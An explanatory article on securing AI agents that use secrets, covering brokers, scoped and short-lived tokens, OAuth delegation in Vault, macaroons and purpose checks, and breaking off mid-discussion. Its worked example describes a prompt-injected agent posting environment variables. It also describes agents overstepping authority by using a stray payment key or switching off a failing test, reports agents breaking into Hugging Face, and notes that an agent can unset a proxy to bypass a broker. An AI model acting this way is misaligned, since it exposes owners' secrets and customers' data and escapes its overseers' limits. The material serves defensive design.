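# Access control for AI agents that use secrets: scoped credentials, declared purposes, revocation and sandboxed commands

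## Why do agents need secrets, and what goes wrong?

Access control for AI agents is the part of computer security that limits what an agent can reach, and what it can do there, with the passwords, keys and tokens its work requires. Most of its ideas are older than language models. Operating systems have had to restrict what programs can do ever since several users first shared one machine. Unlike ordinary programs, agents choose their steps as they go, partly based on text that strangers may have written.

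An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running commands or calling online services. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar definition from the software developer Simon Willison, a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and describes the loop's steps. The software around the model starts a list of messages, called the model's context, with standing instructions and the user's request. The model reads the list and either answers or requests a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the list, and passes the whole list back to the model, until the task ends or the loop hits a limit. Anything a tool prints, such as a test result, a stranger's comment or a password, becomes part of the text that the model reads next.

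Agents need secrets because the services they use, such as databases, code hosts and payment companies, require a credential, which is anything that proves identity or permission. Often the credential is a secret, a value that gives access to whoever holds it. The service cannot tell whether the holder is a developer, the developer's agent or a thief. A database has to receive the password, but the model does not have to see it, because a broker (a service that keeps the secret) can use it for the agent. Without such an arrangement, the agent usually can see the password. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that an agent cannot do a job such as running a database migration without knowing the matching secret.

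Suppose a company has a coding agent run a database migration every night, which is a scripted change to the database's structure or contents. The agent then reports the result in a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before accepting. Its machine holds three secrets: the password to the production database (the live one that customers depend on), a token for the company's code repository, and a key for its payment service. The task needs only the first two. The payment key is left over from when a developer tested the checkout page on that machine. Before starting, the agent reads a description of the problem the migration should fix, which someone outside the company wrote as an issue, an entry in the project's public list of faults.

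### Where the secrets sit

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists where secrets are usually kept on a developer's machine: API keys in environment variables, cloud credentials in a folder of the home directory, tokens in a project's .env file, and the SSH keys that give access to other computers. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts, so the agent inherits them. Any process with the user's permissions can read a configuration file, and coding agents run with those permissions. Command-line logins are easier to overlook. Once a developer logs in to a cloud service, the tool stores a token, and any later command run under that account works, including one from an agent that has never seen the token.

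In November 2025, malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through JavaScript packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed the stolen data. The 6,943 machines had held 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked at the time of the analysis. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. About 59% of the machines were servers that build and test code automatically, the sort that would run a nightly migration. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, thinks the count is low because the malware did not search the folders where agents keep their memory.

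Agents create new places where secrets can be exposed. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them confirmed as working. Popular setup guides often tell people to paste the key straight into the file. In *The New .env*, the security company Radware found hundreds of public projects with a live password or key in the instruction file that tells a coding agent how the project works. Once an agent prints a secret, the secret also stays in the agent's context (the list of messages), is sent to the model again at the next step, and may end up in a saved transcript.

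### Error

Secrets can be compromised in three ways, and the simplest doesn't involve an attacker. The migration fails to connect to the database, so the agent prints all of its environment variables to find out which address it is using. It then copies the output into the pull request as evidence of the failure. Anyone who can read the repository can now see all three secrets.

A slower version of this has already happened many times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs most commands, and a developer tired of being asked can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then writes a rule into a settings file in the project folder. If the rule records an exact command, it includes any password typed into that command, so a developer who approved the migration this way with the database password on the command line would leave the password in the file in plain text.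 iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports on a search by the security firm Apiiro, published in November 2026. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the settings file on public GitHub, and 1,122 of them, about 1%, held at least one real secret. Including older versions of the file, shared settings and saved chat transcripts, it found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro did not test the secrets, so nobody knows how many still worked.

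Scanners that search code for secrets caught only some of the exposed files. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215. The tools look for the typical format of a key, as Cybernews explains, so they can miss a password that looks like any other word in a database command. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, argued that people must have added the exposed files by hand, because the program sets Git, the tool that tracks code changes, to ignore them. Apiiro's figures are only partly consistent with that, because Claude had co-authored the commit (the saved set of changes) that altered the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

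Agents seem to have leaked secrets more often than people did for most of 2025. GitGuardian scanned about 1.94 billion public commits from that year and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than the year before. Commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all commits. By month, Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per thousand commits, roughly 2.4 times the human rate, and was 13 per thousand in December, about the same as the human rate. The yearly and monthly figures must rest on different counts, since a yearly average cannot exceed the highest month, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rates. The data are also observational. For much of the year Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as people's, which left more room for a stray key, and developers can always override a warning. By the end of 2025 this agent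 seems to have leaked about as often as people did, while the number of its commits had grown from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

A leak also lasts. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, over 64% of them still worked in January 2026.

### Prompt injection

In the second kind of harm, someone tries to obtain the secrets. They can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In the example, the outsider's issue describes a real fault and ends by asking anyone working on it to attach a full list of their environment variables so that others can reproduce the problem. The agent complies and posts the database password, the repository token and the payment key in a public comment.

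The loop described above is vulnerable because the user's request and the stranger's issue both arrive as text in one list, and nothing outside the model enforces a difference between them. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents that run on a user's own computer and handle mail, files and accounts, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. They excluded coding agents because they judged that those work in more tightly controlled environments. But coding agents run on the same loop, and the attack works on them too. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* reports a warning from the firm Aikido Security that attackers can hide instructions in issues, pull requests and commits, and that tools including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI may treat them as commands. Aikido, which like GitGuardian and Apiiro sells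 protection against the risks it reports, says its tests found that at least five Fortune 500 companies were exposed.

Telling the agent in its instructions to ignore such requests offers limited protection. The warning is more text in the same list, and as Pirch and colleagues point out, later text can override it.

Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. They call it the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority on their behalf. The standard illustration is a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler has permission to write to a protected folder because it keeps usage records there. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Every permission check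 passes because the compiler is allowed to write there. The outsider in the example is in the same position as this user. He has no database password, but the agent does, so the database receives a valid login.

The deputy has no way to keep information apart from permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes that what an agent reads during a task can inform its decisions without granting it any authority. The agent may learn from the issue which column of the database is wrong, but nothing in the issue can authorise it to publish a password. This rule is hard to enforce because the model receives both information and permission as text.

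### Exceeding its authority

The third kind of harm comes from an agent that oversteps its authority while working on the user's task. Suppose the migration has to fill a new column with each customer's payment status, and some records are missing. The agent looks around the machine, finds the payment key, queries the payment service, fills the gaps and reports success. Or a failing test blocks the pull request, and the agent switches the test off because the repository token happens to carry administrator rights. In both cases nobody deceived the agent and the result looks like good work, but the agent did not have permission to do what it did. Zhou and Zhang observe that finishing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within the authority its user gave it. Sufficiently capable agents can do far more damage in the same way, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting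 company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

In November 2026, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a more everyday case, relying on the word of a security vendor, NordLayer. A coding assistant had read a whole configuration file in 10 sessions over three weeks. Then, during a routine code review, it could not find the file and retrieved all of the machine's environment variables instead. Production passwords and tokens for a personnel system leaked. This was probably a mix of error and excess. Reading a whole file is careless, while retrieving the entire environment because one file is missing looks more like going too far to finish a task. One vendor's account of one case doesn't establish how common this is. The assistant admitted that it had leaked secrets, but a model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

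The causes need different defences. A check on whether an action relates to the task would probably stop the agent from posting its environment variables at a stranger's request, but it might well allow the payment query, which serves the migration. A filter for hostile text does not stop a careless log from exposing secrets. NVIDIA treats prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents and explicitly leaves inaccurate output to the user. That is a defensible limit for a guide, but it excludes most of what Apiiro counted. Removing the payment key from the machine would have kept it out of both leaks and made the payment query impossible. It would not have protected the database password, which the agent needs, or stopped the agent from switching off the test with the repository token.

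### Principles from older systems

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that people still apply to this problem. Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs. For the migration, this rules out the payment key and a database password that can delete tables when the job only adds a column. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every protected object, with no way to bypass the check, so a developer's approval of a different command last week does not authorize a new one.

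Some component has to check each access, and security engineers call it a reference monitor. They usually trace the concept to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions: every protected operation passes through it, the programs it controls cannot alter it, and it is simple enough for someone to verify that it works. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids it to print secrets meets none of them. Many real checks also fall short on the second condition. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could also reach the access-control code.

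Least privilege and complete mediation are both harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. Least privilege requires knowing what the job needs, but as Zhou and Zhang note, the agent chooses among plans that need different permissions. It may find out only halfway through the migration that it has to read a second table. If its permissions are too narrow, it stops at two in the morning, but giving it enough for every possible plan would violate least privilege. Complete mediation is difficult because one action can set off many others. A monitor that inspects the agent's commands can check the request to run the migration script but not what the script then does, and NVIDIA warns that attackers often use an approved tool to reach a forbidden one.

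The glossary of the 1975 paper also defines confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The company wants something close to this from its agent, which must use the production database but must not release its contents or password.

The company can intervene at five points in the nightly job. The first is issuing, before the job starts, when somebody chooses which credentials the agent gets and what each one permits. The second is deciding, when the agent asks to use a credential and a rule, a model or a person approves or refuses the request. The third is revoking, when the company withdraws access because the job has ended or something looks wrong. The fourth is executing, when the agent's commands run and the operating system can limit which files and programs they touch, regardless of why the agent ran them. The fifth is sending.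 A password that the agent has read reaches an outsider only if something carries it off the machine, and the company can block most of the routes out, but not the pull request, which the job requires.

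## How can an agent get only the access its task needs?

The agent still has to use the database password and the repository token after the payment key is gone from the machine. The company can choose what form this access takes, and that choice largely determines how much damage can be done by an injected agent, which is one that has started to follow instructions planted by a stranger.

### Four arrangements

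In the simplest arrangement, the agent holds the secret itself, as in the example so far. When the outsider asks for a list of environment variables in the issue, he gets a database password. It works for everything the account is allowed to do, from any machine that can reach the database, until somebody changes it, so he could still use it weeks after the job ends.

Alternatively, a broker can keep the long-lived secret and give the agent a short-lived token scoped to certain operations on certain resources. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) describes how the broker presents the real credential to the service, which issues a temporary one derived from it for the agent to use directly. The large cloud providers all issue such tokens, and GitHub issues tokens limited to particular repositories. If the token lets an agent open pull requests in one repository for ten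 minutes, an injected agent can still post the token, and whoever sees it can use it until it expires. The agent can also use the token to do harm, for instance by opening a pull request full of customer data.

*Agent Vault*, a tool announcement from the secret-management software company Infisical, correctly points out that a short lifetime does not stop an attacker from taking a credential. But a short-lived token that leaks into a settings file tonight will be useless to anyone who finds the file next month. A short lifetime helps much less against an attacker whose program reads new comments as they appear.

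Agent Vault is a broker that adds the credential to the agent's outgoing request, so the agent never holds it. An operator stores the keys in Agent Vault and lists the service each key belongs to. The operator then sets the HTTPS_PROXY environment variable, which makes most programs send their web traffic to Agent Vault, and installs a certificate so that those programs accept Agent Vault in place of the real service. When the agent calls the repository, Agent Vault decrypts the request, removes any credential the agent attached, adds the stored one, and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.

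An injected agent cannot post a key it has never received, but it can still send the service any request the broker will forward, such as one that deletes a branch. If the account behind the key can create other accounts or keys, the agent can make a new credential and post that. The proxy setting also contains the agent's own credential for Agent Vault, so the agent would publish that credential if it posted all its environment variables. An outsider who could reach the proxy could then use it to send requests.

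Infisical chose to work on web traffic, arguing that every request an agent makes ends up as an HTTPS connection. That holds for the repository and the payment service but probably not for the database. Most databases use their own protocols, and their client programs ignore HTTPS_PROXY. For the migration, the company would need a proxy built for its database or a temporary database account for each run.

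In the narrowest arrangement, a custodian keeps the credential and carries out one approved operation. Zhou and Zhang describe a research design of this type, SUDP, in which the user approves an operation written in a standard form. The custodian checks that the approval is valid and that the request matches it, then performs the operation itself. The company could approve "apply migration script 114 to the customers table", together with a fingerprint of the script so that nobody can swap it for another. An injected agent could still trigger the migration at a bad moment or misreport the result, but it could not read the customers' names or delete the table. But somebody has to know the operation in advance, so an agent investigating why a migration fails cannot get far with a single approved command.

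MiniScope, another research system in the survey, gives the agent more freedom. It selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan and forwards the agent's requests for one session, without showing the agent a reusable credential.

Designers disagree about the best default. Hartman recommends short-lived tokens and keeps the proxy for services that cannot issue them or cannot check who is presenting them. He accepts that a proxy isolates the secret better, but every call then makes two hops, the proxy has to understand each service's format, and all calls through it stop if it fails. These drawbacks are serious for thousands of agents making constant calls but trivial for one migration a night. As a last resort for old services, Hartman also allows giving the agent the real key and scheduling its cancellation for the end of the task. This is only slightly better than handing over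 the key with no scheduled cancellation, because the key keeps working if the cancellation fails.

### Delegated authorization step by step

To decide what an agent may do, a service must identify the agent, the person it acts for, and what that person has allowed. A password doesn't provide any of this information. OAuth, the usual standard for delegating access, lets a person authorize an application to act for them at a service without giving the application their password. An authorization server checks who the person is and issues an access token, which the application presents to the service.

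HashiCorp's Vault, a store from which programs fetch secrets, now accepts such tokens from agents. *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes a developer, Danielle, who wants an agent to do the first review of each pull request. Danielle is allowed to read both the repository tokens and the production secrets, but the agent should get only one repository token. The same steps apply to the migration.

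The first step is to identify the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates authenticating the agent's software from authenticating the user and recording what the user delegated. Many agents act under the user's login, so nobody can tell from the service's logs whether the user or the agent deleted a table. In Vault, an operator registers the agent under its own identity, and Vault refuses OAuth tokens from unregistered agents.

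The token then has to show whom the agent acts for. Its "sub" (subject) field identifies the developer, and its "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The agent's software gets this token through a procedure called token exchange, in which it sends the developer's token to the authorization server and receives a new one that names both.

Next comes what the token permits. In ordinary OAuth this is a short label, such as "read" or "send mail". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows a structured description in a field named authorization_details. The following entry, adapted from HashiCorp's example, permits reading one secret and nothing else:

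```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "vault:path_access",
    "path": "company-kv/data/migration/db-password",
    "capabilities": ["read"]
  }
]
```

Vault uses the type to interpret the entry, and an entry with any other type grants nothing. The path is the exact location of the secret. The capabilities are the operations allowed there, so a token with this entry cannot overwrite the password or list the secrets stored alongside it.

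Finally, Vault verifies the token's signature with the authorization server's public keys and confirms that the token comes from the expected issuer, is meant for this Vault server and has not expired. It then looks up the developer's permissions and the maximum permissions allowed to the agent, and checks the request against both and against the entry above. If every check passes, Vault returns the secret and logs the identities of both the developer and the agent.

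Vault returns the password in plain text, so once the agent has read it, the agent can leak it like any other password. HashiCorp therefore overstates the benefit when it claims that the arrangement eliminates the risk of exposing persistent credentials. The arrangement does keep the password off the disk before the job starts, and it lets only this agent fetch it. But the expiry date on the Vault token does not shorten the password's life. To fix this, the company would have to replace the password at that path with a temporary credential, such as a database account that Vault creates for the run and deletes afterwards.

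The task also runs at two in the morning, when nobody is at a browser to approve the request as Danielle does in the tutorial. HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* describes autonomous agents that act under their own identity, with permissions that depend on the agent's own policies and the limits in the token. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, would have a person define a template for the task once. Each night's run would then get a new credential within that template, and the agent could not influence what the template contains.

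### Why the result should be an intersection

When an agent acts for a user, Vault allows only what three separate sets of permissions have in common. The user's rights, U, are what the developer may do. The agent's ceiling, C, is the most that this agent may ever do for anyone, and the people who run Vault set it. The task's grant, G, is what tonight's token permits. For the migration they might look like this:

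```
U = {change customers, change orders, query payments, open pull request}
C = {change customers, change orders, change billing, open pull request}
G = {change customers, change billing, query payments, open pull request}

U ∩ C ∩ G = {change customers, open pull request}
```

Each set blocks one thing that the other two would allow. The developer has no rights over the billing table, so without U the agent would become a confused deputy, using its own access to do what the developer isn't allowed to do. The grant includes a payment query that someone copied from an older job, and only the ceiling removes it. The developer and the agent are both allowed to change the orders table on other nights, but tonight's grant leaves it out. Different people set these limits at different times, so one person's mistake is less likely to give the agent access it shouldn't have.

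HashiCorp's tutorial demonstrates this with four requests. Vault lets the agent read the repository token. It doesn't let the agent overwrite that token or read a production password, because the ceiling forbids both, even though Danielle may do them. Vault also refuses a read that Danielle's rights and the ceiling both permit, because the token's entry names a different path.

The intersection does little to restrict an agent if all three sets are broad, and a company in a hurry may leave them that way. In the beta version of Vault, a token without `authorization_details` also allowed too much access, because Vault fell back on U ∩ C, which in the example includes the orders table. The released version rejects such tokens by default, although an operator can turn off the requirement for applications that don't yet include `authorization_details` in their tokens.

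A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to choose G before the agent has chosen its plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest making the plan fit the grant. The agent should look for a plan π that does the job well enough and needs only permissions already in G, or A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions π requires. Suppose the new column needs each customer's payment status. One plan queries the payment service, and another copies the status from a field already in the customers table. Granting the exact minimum for the first plan would still give the agent access to payments, which the task doesn't require. If no plan fits, the agent can ask for a wider grant or deliver less. Zhou and Zhang also propose giving the agent limited permission to explore first, which would help with the second table discovered halfway through if exploring needs less access than making the change.

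### Tokens that work only for their holder

Anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another extension of OAuth, ties the token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The client program generates the pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the authorization server, which links the token to it. With every request, the client sends the token and a short proof signed with the private key. The service checks the signature against the public key, so someone who has only the token cannot use it.

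How much this helps depends on where the private key is kept. In Hartman's design, the agent generates the key pair, and he accepts that an attacker who extracts both the private key and the token defeats the scheme. An agent that prints its whole environment might well reveal both. Silverlock gives the key to the harness (the software that runs the model's tools), and the model never receives it. This is clearly better for the migration, because the issue can then expose at most a token that nobody else can use.

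DPoP's signed proof covers a request's method and address but not its contents. A proof for "add a comment in this repository" is valid whether the comment contains test results or a password. Silverlock therefore has the enforcement software finalize the complete request, including its arguments, authorize that exact version, and send it unchanged. DPoP also doesn't stop a prompt-injected agent that makes requests through the harness, because the harness signs them like any others.

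### Passing on less than you have

Suppose the migration agent hands the testing to a second agent. The second agent only needs to read the test results, but if the migration agent passes on its own token, the second agent gets all of the migration agent's access. Permissions should therefore only shrink each time one agent delegates to another, which security engineers call attenuation.

Token exchange can narrow access when one agent delegates to another. The first agent's software asks the authorization server for a narrower token for the helper, and nested "act" fields record every agent in the chain. But as Silverlock notes, the server's own policy determines what the new token permits, so the standard doesn't guarantee narrower access. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, think OAuth is a poor fit for long chains because a token's contents are fixed once issued, each handover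 needs another token, and agents come up with actions that nobody listed in a scope. Their alternative stores each delegation as a link in a graph, with conditions such as an expiry time, and evaluates the chain when a request arrives. In October 2025, South listed the lack of clear ways to narrow access along such chains as an open problem.

Macaroons, a token format used by one system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, build the narrowing into the token. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key:

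```
s0 = HMAC(k, id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "test results only")
```

Here k is a key that only the service has, and id identifies the token. The first agent receives id and s0. It adds the two restrictions, computes s1 and then s2, and gives id, the restrictions and s2 to the helper. The helper can add a third restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove "test results only" because that would require s1, which it never received. The service recomputes the chain from k, checks that the last code matches the one it received, and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

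The mathematics guarantees that access cannot grow as it is delegated, but the first grant can still be wrong. Some systems have a language model choose the initial scope by matching the task's description to the available permissions, and a mistake in that choice carries through the whole chain. Separate limits can also add up to more than the user authorized. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, but the agent delegates to two others that may each buy one, and the user ends up with two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which they reserve a purchase before making it.

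### Restrictions lost in translation

A carefully chosen permission passes through several systems before anything enforces it, and it can become broader along the way. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to email one summary to Alice. The policy correctly records the permitted content and recipient, but when the system issues a credential for the mail service, the only permission available is a general one to send mail. The mail service checks that the credential is genuine and permits sending, so it will also deliver the summary to Bob, or the whole customer list to a stranger, even though every component has followed its own rules.

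They state the condition that such a system has to meet as follows:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects that these credentials and rules allow, whether or not the agent ever produces them. Each effect is a concrete event, such as a call to the mail service with a particular address and attachment. The function α translates each event into the policy's terms, so that the call becomes "send S to Bob". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, and ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. In the example, the right side contains only "send S to Alice", but the left side contains every possible email, so the condition fails even if the agent writes only to Alice.

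The condition only limits what the agent can do, so a system that blocks some permitted emails still meets it, though it does less useful work. A system with a general mail token can also meet it if a broker checks the recipient and content before the request reaches the mail service.

The migration has the same problem in a worse form. The company wants to permit only adding a column to the customers table. In a PostgreSQL database, an ordinary account can do that only if it owns the table, and an owner can also delete the table. Vault can limit the job to reading that account's password, but the job can then use all of the account's rights, including those it doesn't need. To restrict the job further, the company would need a custodian that runs only the approved script, or a proxy that reads each database command and rejects any that the migration doesn't need.

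Software can sometimes check the condition automatically. This requires the policy and tool descriptions to be in a simple formal language, such as lists of permitted recipients. When it is unclear which resources a call will touch, α must include every resource it might touch, and the agent must have no way around the controls. In practice, the tool descriptions seem to be the least reliable of these. If a reporting tool starts forwarding its data to an outside service, its name and arguments may stay the same, and a check based on the old description will still approve it.

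### Products and proposals

Some of these controls are available now. According to HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026), Vault's agent support entered public beta on 17 June 2026 and became ready for production on 1 September, for customers with an Enterprise licence or HashiCorp's dedicated hosted version. Agent Vault is open source, but Infisical launched it as a research preview and calls it experimental. Short-lived cloud and repository tokens are older than both and widely used.

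The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture that describes the parts of a system and what each must guarantee. Existing standards cover its short-lived credentials and its tokens tied to a holder, but not its task templates or how it coordinates limits between the harness and the network. Silverlock's account of a nightly finance job is a worked example rather than an experiment. HashiCorp's four requests show that the rules work as designed, but don't test them against an attacker.

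CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Hartman submitted it in March 2026 without the backing of a working group, and it was set to expire on 30 September 2026. Sweeney submitted another individual draft in July, which would tie delegation tokens to specific operations and keep the underlying OAuth tokens from the agent. The IETF's working group on identity for software workloads adopted a third draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it with its own version. Adoption only begins the standards process, but the draft describes how to apply OAuth and other existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol, so OAuth is probably the safer choice for a company building now. MiniScope and SUDP remain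 research designs.

### What a broker cannot prevent

A broker stops an agent from copying a secret, but the agent can still use its access to do harm. Suppose the company puts both the database and the repository behind brokers, and the issue now contains a request for a sample of the affected rows instead of environment variables. The agent queries the customers table through one broker and posts two hundred names and addresses through the other. Both requests come from the right agent, carry valid credentials and go to approved services.

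One reply is that preventing the secret from being copied helps a good deal by itself. Someone who has a password can use it at any time from their own machine, and leaked secrets often keep working for years. An outsider who has to work through the agent can act only while the agent is running, and only through a broker that can log and refuse each request. The proxy and the custodian provide this control over each request, but a short-lived token does not. The agent uses the token to call the service directly, so the broker handles the issuing of the token but none of the calls that follow.

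Silverlock's more ambitious proposal is to remove permissions as the task proceeds. In his finance example, an agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to a chat channel. It is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness holds it back and removes the agent's access to the processor and the support cases. It shows the report to the model only after every control has confirmed the change. Later, the agent reads a planted note in one ledger with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness refuses, though the agent could have done this when the job started. The agent posts the summary through a function that accepts only status values and totals, not free text.

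In the migration, this would let the agent read customer rows only after it could no longer write free text in the repository. The pull request would then include a report with fixed fields, such as the migration's number, whether it succeeded and how many rows it changed. It could not include the agent's explanation of an unexpected failure, which may be what the reviewers most need. Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, through an output format that allows too much, or along a path the controls do not cover.

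An agent can also bypass the broker by unsetting HTTPS_PROXY, so Infisical tells users to block all outbound network traffic that doesn't go through the broker. Hartman adds that an agent hijacked by prompt injection may find other credentials on the same machine, in a configuration file or in another program's memory. Moving a payment key into a broker therefore adds almost no protection if the company leaves the old copy in the .env file.

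### All the secrets in one place

The other common objection is that a broker puts secrets in one place, so an attacker no longer has to gather them from many. Hartman cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. The attackers planted code in its software packages that stole passwords and keys from any machine running the affected versions, and he gives an estimate of about 500,000 corporate identities affected. The case supports the objection only in part, because the code also took unrelated secrets stored outside the gateway, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and .env files.

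Three recent fixes to Vault are more direct evidence that the component enforcing the intersection can itself be wrong. On 7 October 2026 HashiCorp fixed a flaw that could let requests get past rules meant to deny them. Two weeks later it fixed another that could turn certain policy names into the root policy, which permits everything. In November it fixed case-sensitive deny rules, under which a ban on "example" had not covered "EXAMPLE". The three fixes came within about five weeks, but they are not reports of attacks.

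Defenders of brokers can answer that the alternative, scattered copies of a secret like those Shai-Hulud 2 collected, is harder to guard and update than a single copy. When HashiCorp fixes a flaw in Vault, a company installs one update.

A broker's design can also limit what an attacker gains from a single break-in. Hartman separates the component that approves requests from the one that handles secrets and delivers credentials only after a signed approval. An attacker who takes over the approving component could approve his own requests but would get short-lived tokens, not the stored passwords, because that component never handles credentials. Taking over the delivering component is more serious because it must briefly hold the real credential while it obtains a token. Hartman concedes that no design of this type can avoid that.

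Hartman's broker also refuses every new request when the approving component, the secret store or the log is unavailable. A fault in the broker therefore stops the company's migration, and the developer on call at night will want a copy of the password stored outside the broker. He proposes an emergency procedure that requires two people, expires after 30 minutes by default and must be reviewed afterwards. This is safer than a spare copy of the password, but a small company may struggle to find two people available at night.

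## What does a declared purpose add?

A broker can limit the migration agent to the operations that the database account permits, but the scope alone doesn't show whether a permitted operation is related to the migration. Suppose the agent logs in to the production database twice tonight. In the first login, it runs script 114, which adds a column to the customers table. In the second, it reads two hundred customers' names and addresses from that table for the stranger who wrote the issue. Both logins use the same password and the same account, which owns the table, so the database accepts both.

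The two logins have different purposes. A declared purpose is the reason an agent gives for a request. The system records that reason and compares it with what the secret is for and what the task needs. The company could register the password for schema changes and require a reason with each request. "Apply migration 114" would match, and "copy customer rows into a public comment" would not. But an agent that follows planted instructions may give a better-sounding reason, a problem that worried the people who first proposed purpose checks.

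### Purposes attached to data

Declared purposes come from privacy research. Privacy laws often limit what an organization may use personal data for, whereas ordinary access control limits only who may read it. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan et al., 2002) sketches a database that stores each customer's data together with the purposes the customer agreed to. Every query also carries a purpose. Before running a query, the database checks that the employee may make queries for that purpose and that the purpose covers every field the query touches. It then skips the records of customers who did not agree to that purpose. In the paper's example of an online bookseller, a query tagged "recommendations" finds Bob's past purchases but not those of Alice, who agreed only to "purchase".

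Their example also includes Mallory, a dishonest customer service employee. He tags a query "purchase" and asks for credit card numbers, which the database refuses because only the billing program may see them for that purpose. He then asks for the email addresses of all registered customers under the same false tag. The database allows this because customer service needs addresses to answer questions about orders. Agrawal and colleagues propose to catch him by comparing the query with earlier ones for the same purpose. If customer service normally looks up only customers with open orders, and fewer than 1,000 records a day, his query would be unusual in both respects. The researchers had designed the system but not built it, so the thresholds are illustrations.

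Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, made the comparison of purposes exact. They arrange purposes in a tree, with general ones above specific ones, and give each piece of data a set of allowed purposes (AIP) and a set of prohibited ones (PIP). The purposes that remain usable are

IP* = AIP↓ − PIP↕

where ↓ adds everything below a purpose in the tree and ↕ adds everything above and below it. Suppose the tree has "maintenance" under "general", with "migration" and "backup" under "maintenance". The company allows maintenance for the database password but prohibits backups, because another account makes those:

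```
AIP↓ = {maintenance, migration, backup}
PIP↕ = {general, maintenance, backup}
IP*  = {migration}
```

An agent gains nothing by giving a vague reason. A request for "maintenance" fails, even though one for "migration" succeeds, because maintenance might include a backup, which isn't permitted.

The check depends on knowing the real purpose of a request, which Byun and Li infer largely from the user's role. This works poorly for the migration, because an agent with the role "migration" would be treated as having that purpose in both of tonight's logins, including the one that reads two hundred addresses.

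### When an action is for a purpose

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can see the actions but not the planning. The auditor therefore works out what someone who cared only about the stated purpose could have done, and checks whether the recorded actions are among those possibilities.

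To make this precise, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning. In each state, the planner picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with some probability. The reward measures how well the action serves the purpose. The model discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes i steps later by γ^i, where γ is between 0 and 1. The best plans have the highest expected total discounted reward.

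The paper's main example is a doctor who takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to his own private practice for a further test. He says the referral was for treatment, but he also profits from it. In the model, the X-ray shows the problem clearly with probability 0.9, and he can then diagnose without the test. Otherwise he needs the test, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12, discounted by a factor γ for each step it takes. When the X-ray shows the problem clearly, diagnosing immediately is worth 12γ and sending the record first is worth 12γ². If γ is 0.9, for example, these are 10.8 and 9.72. The best plan for treatment therefore never includes a referral after a clear X-ray, so a log that shows one proves a violation.

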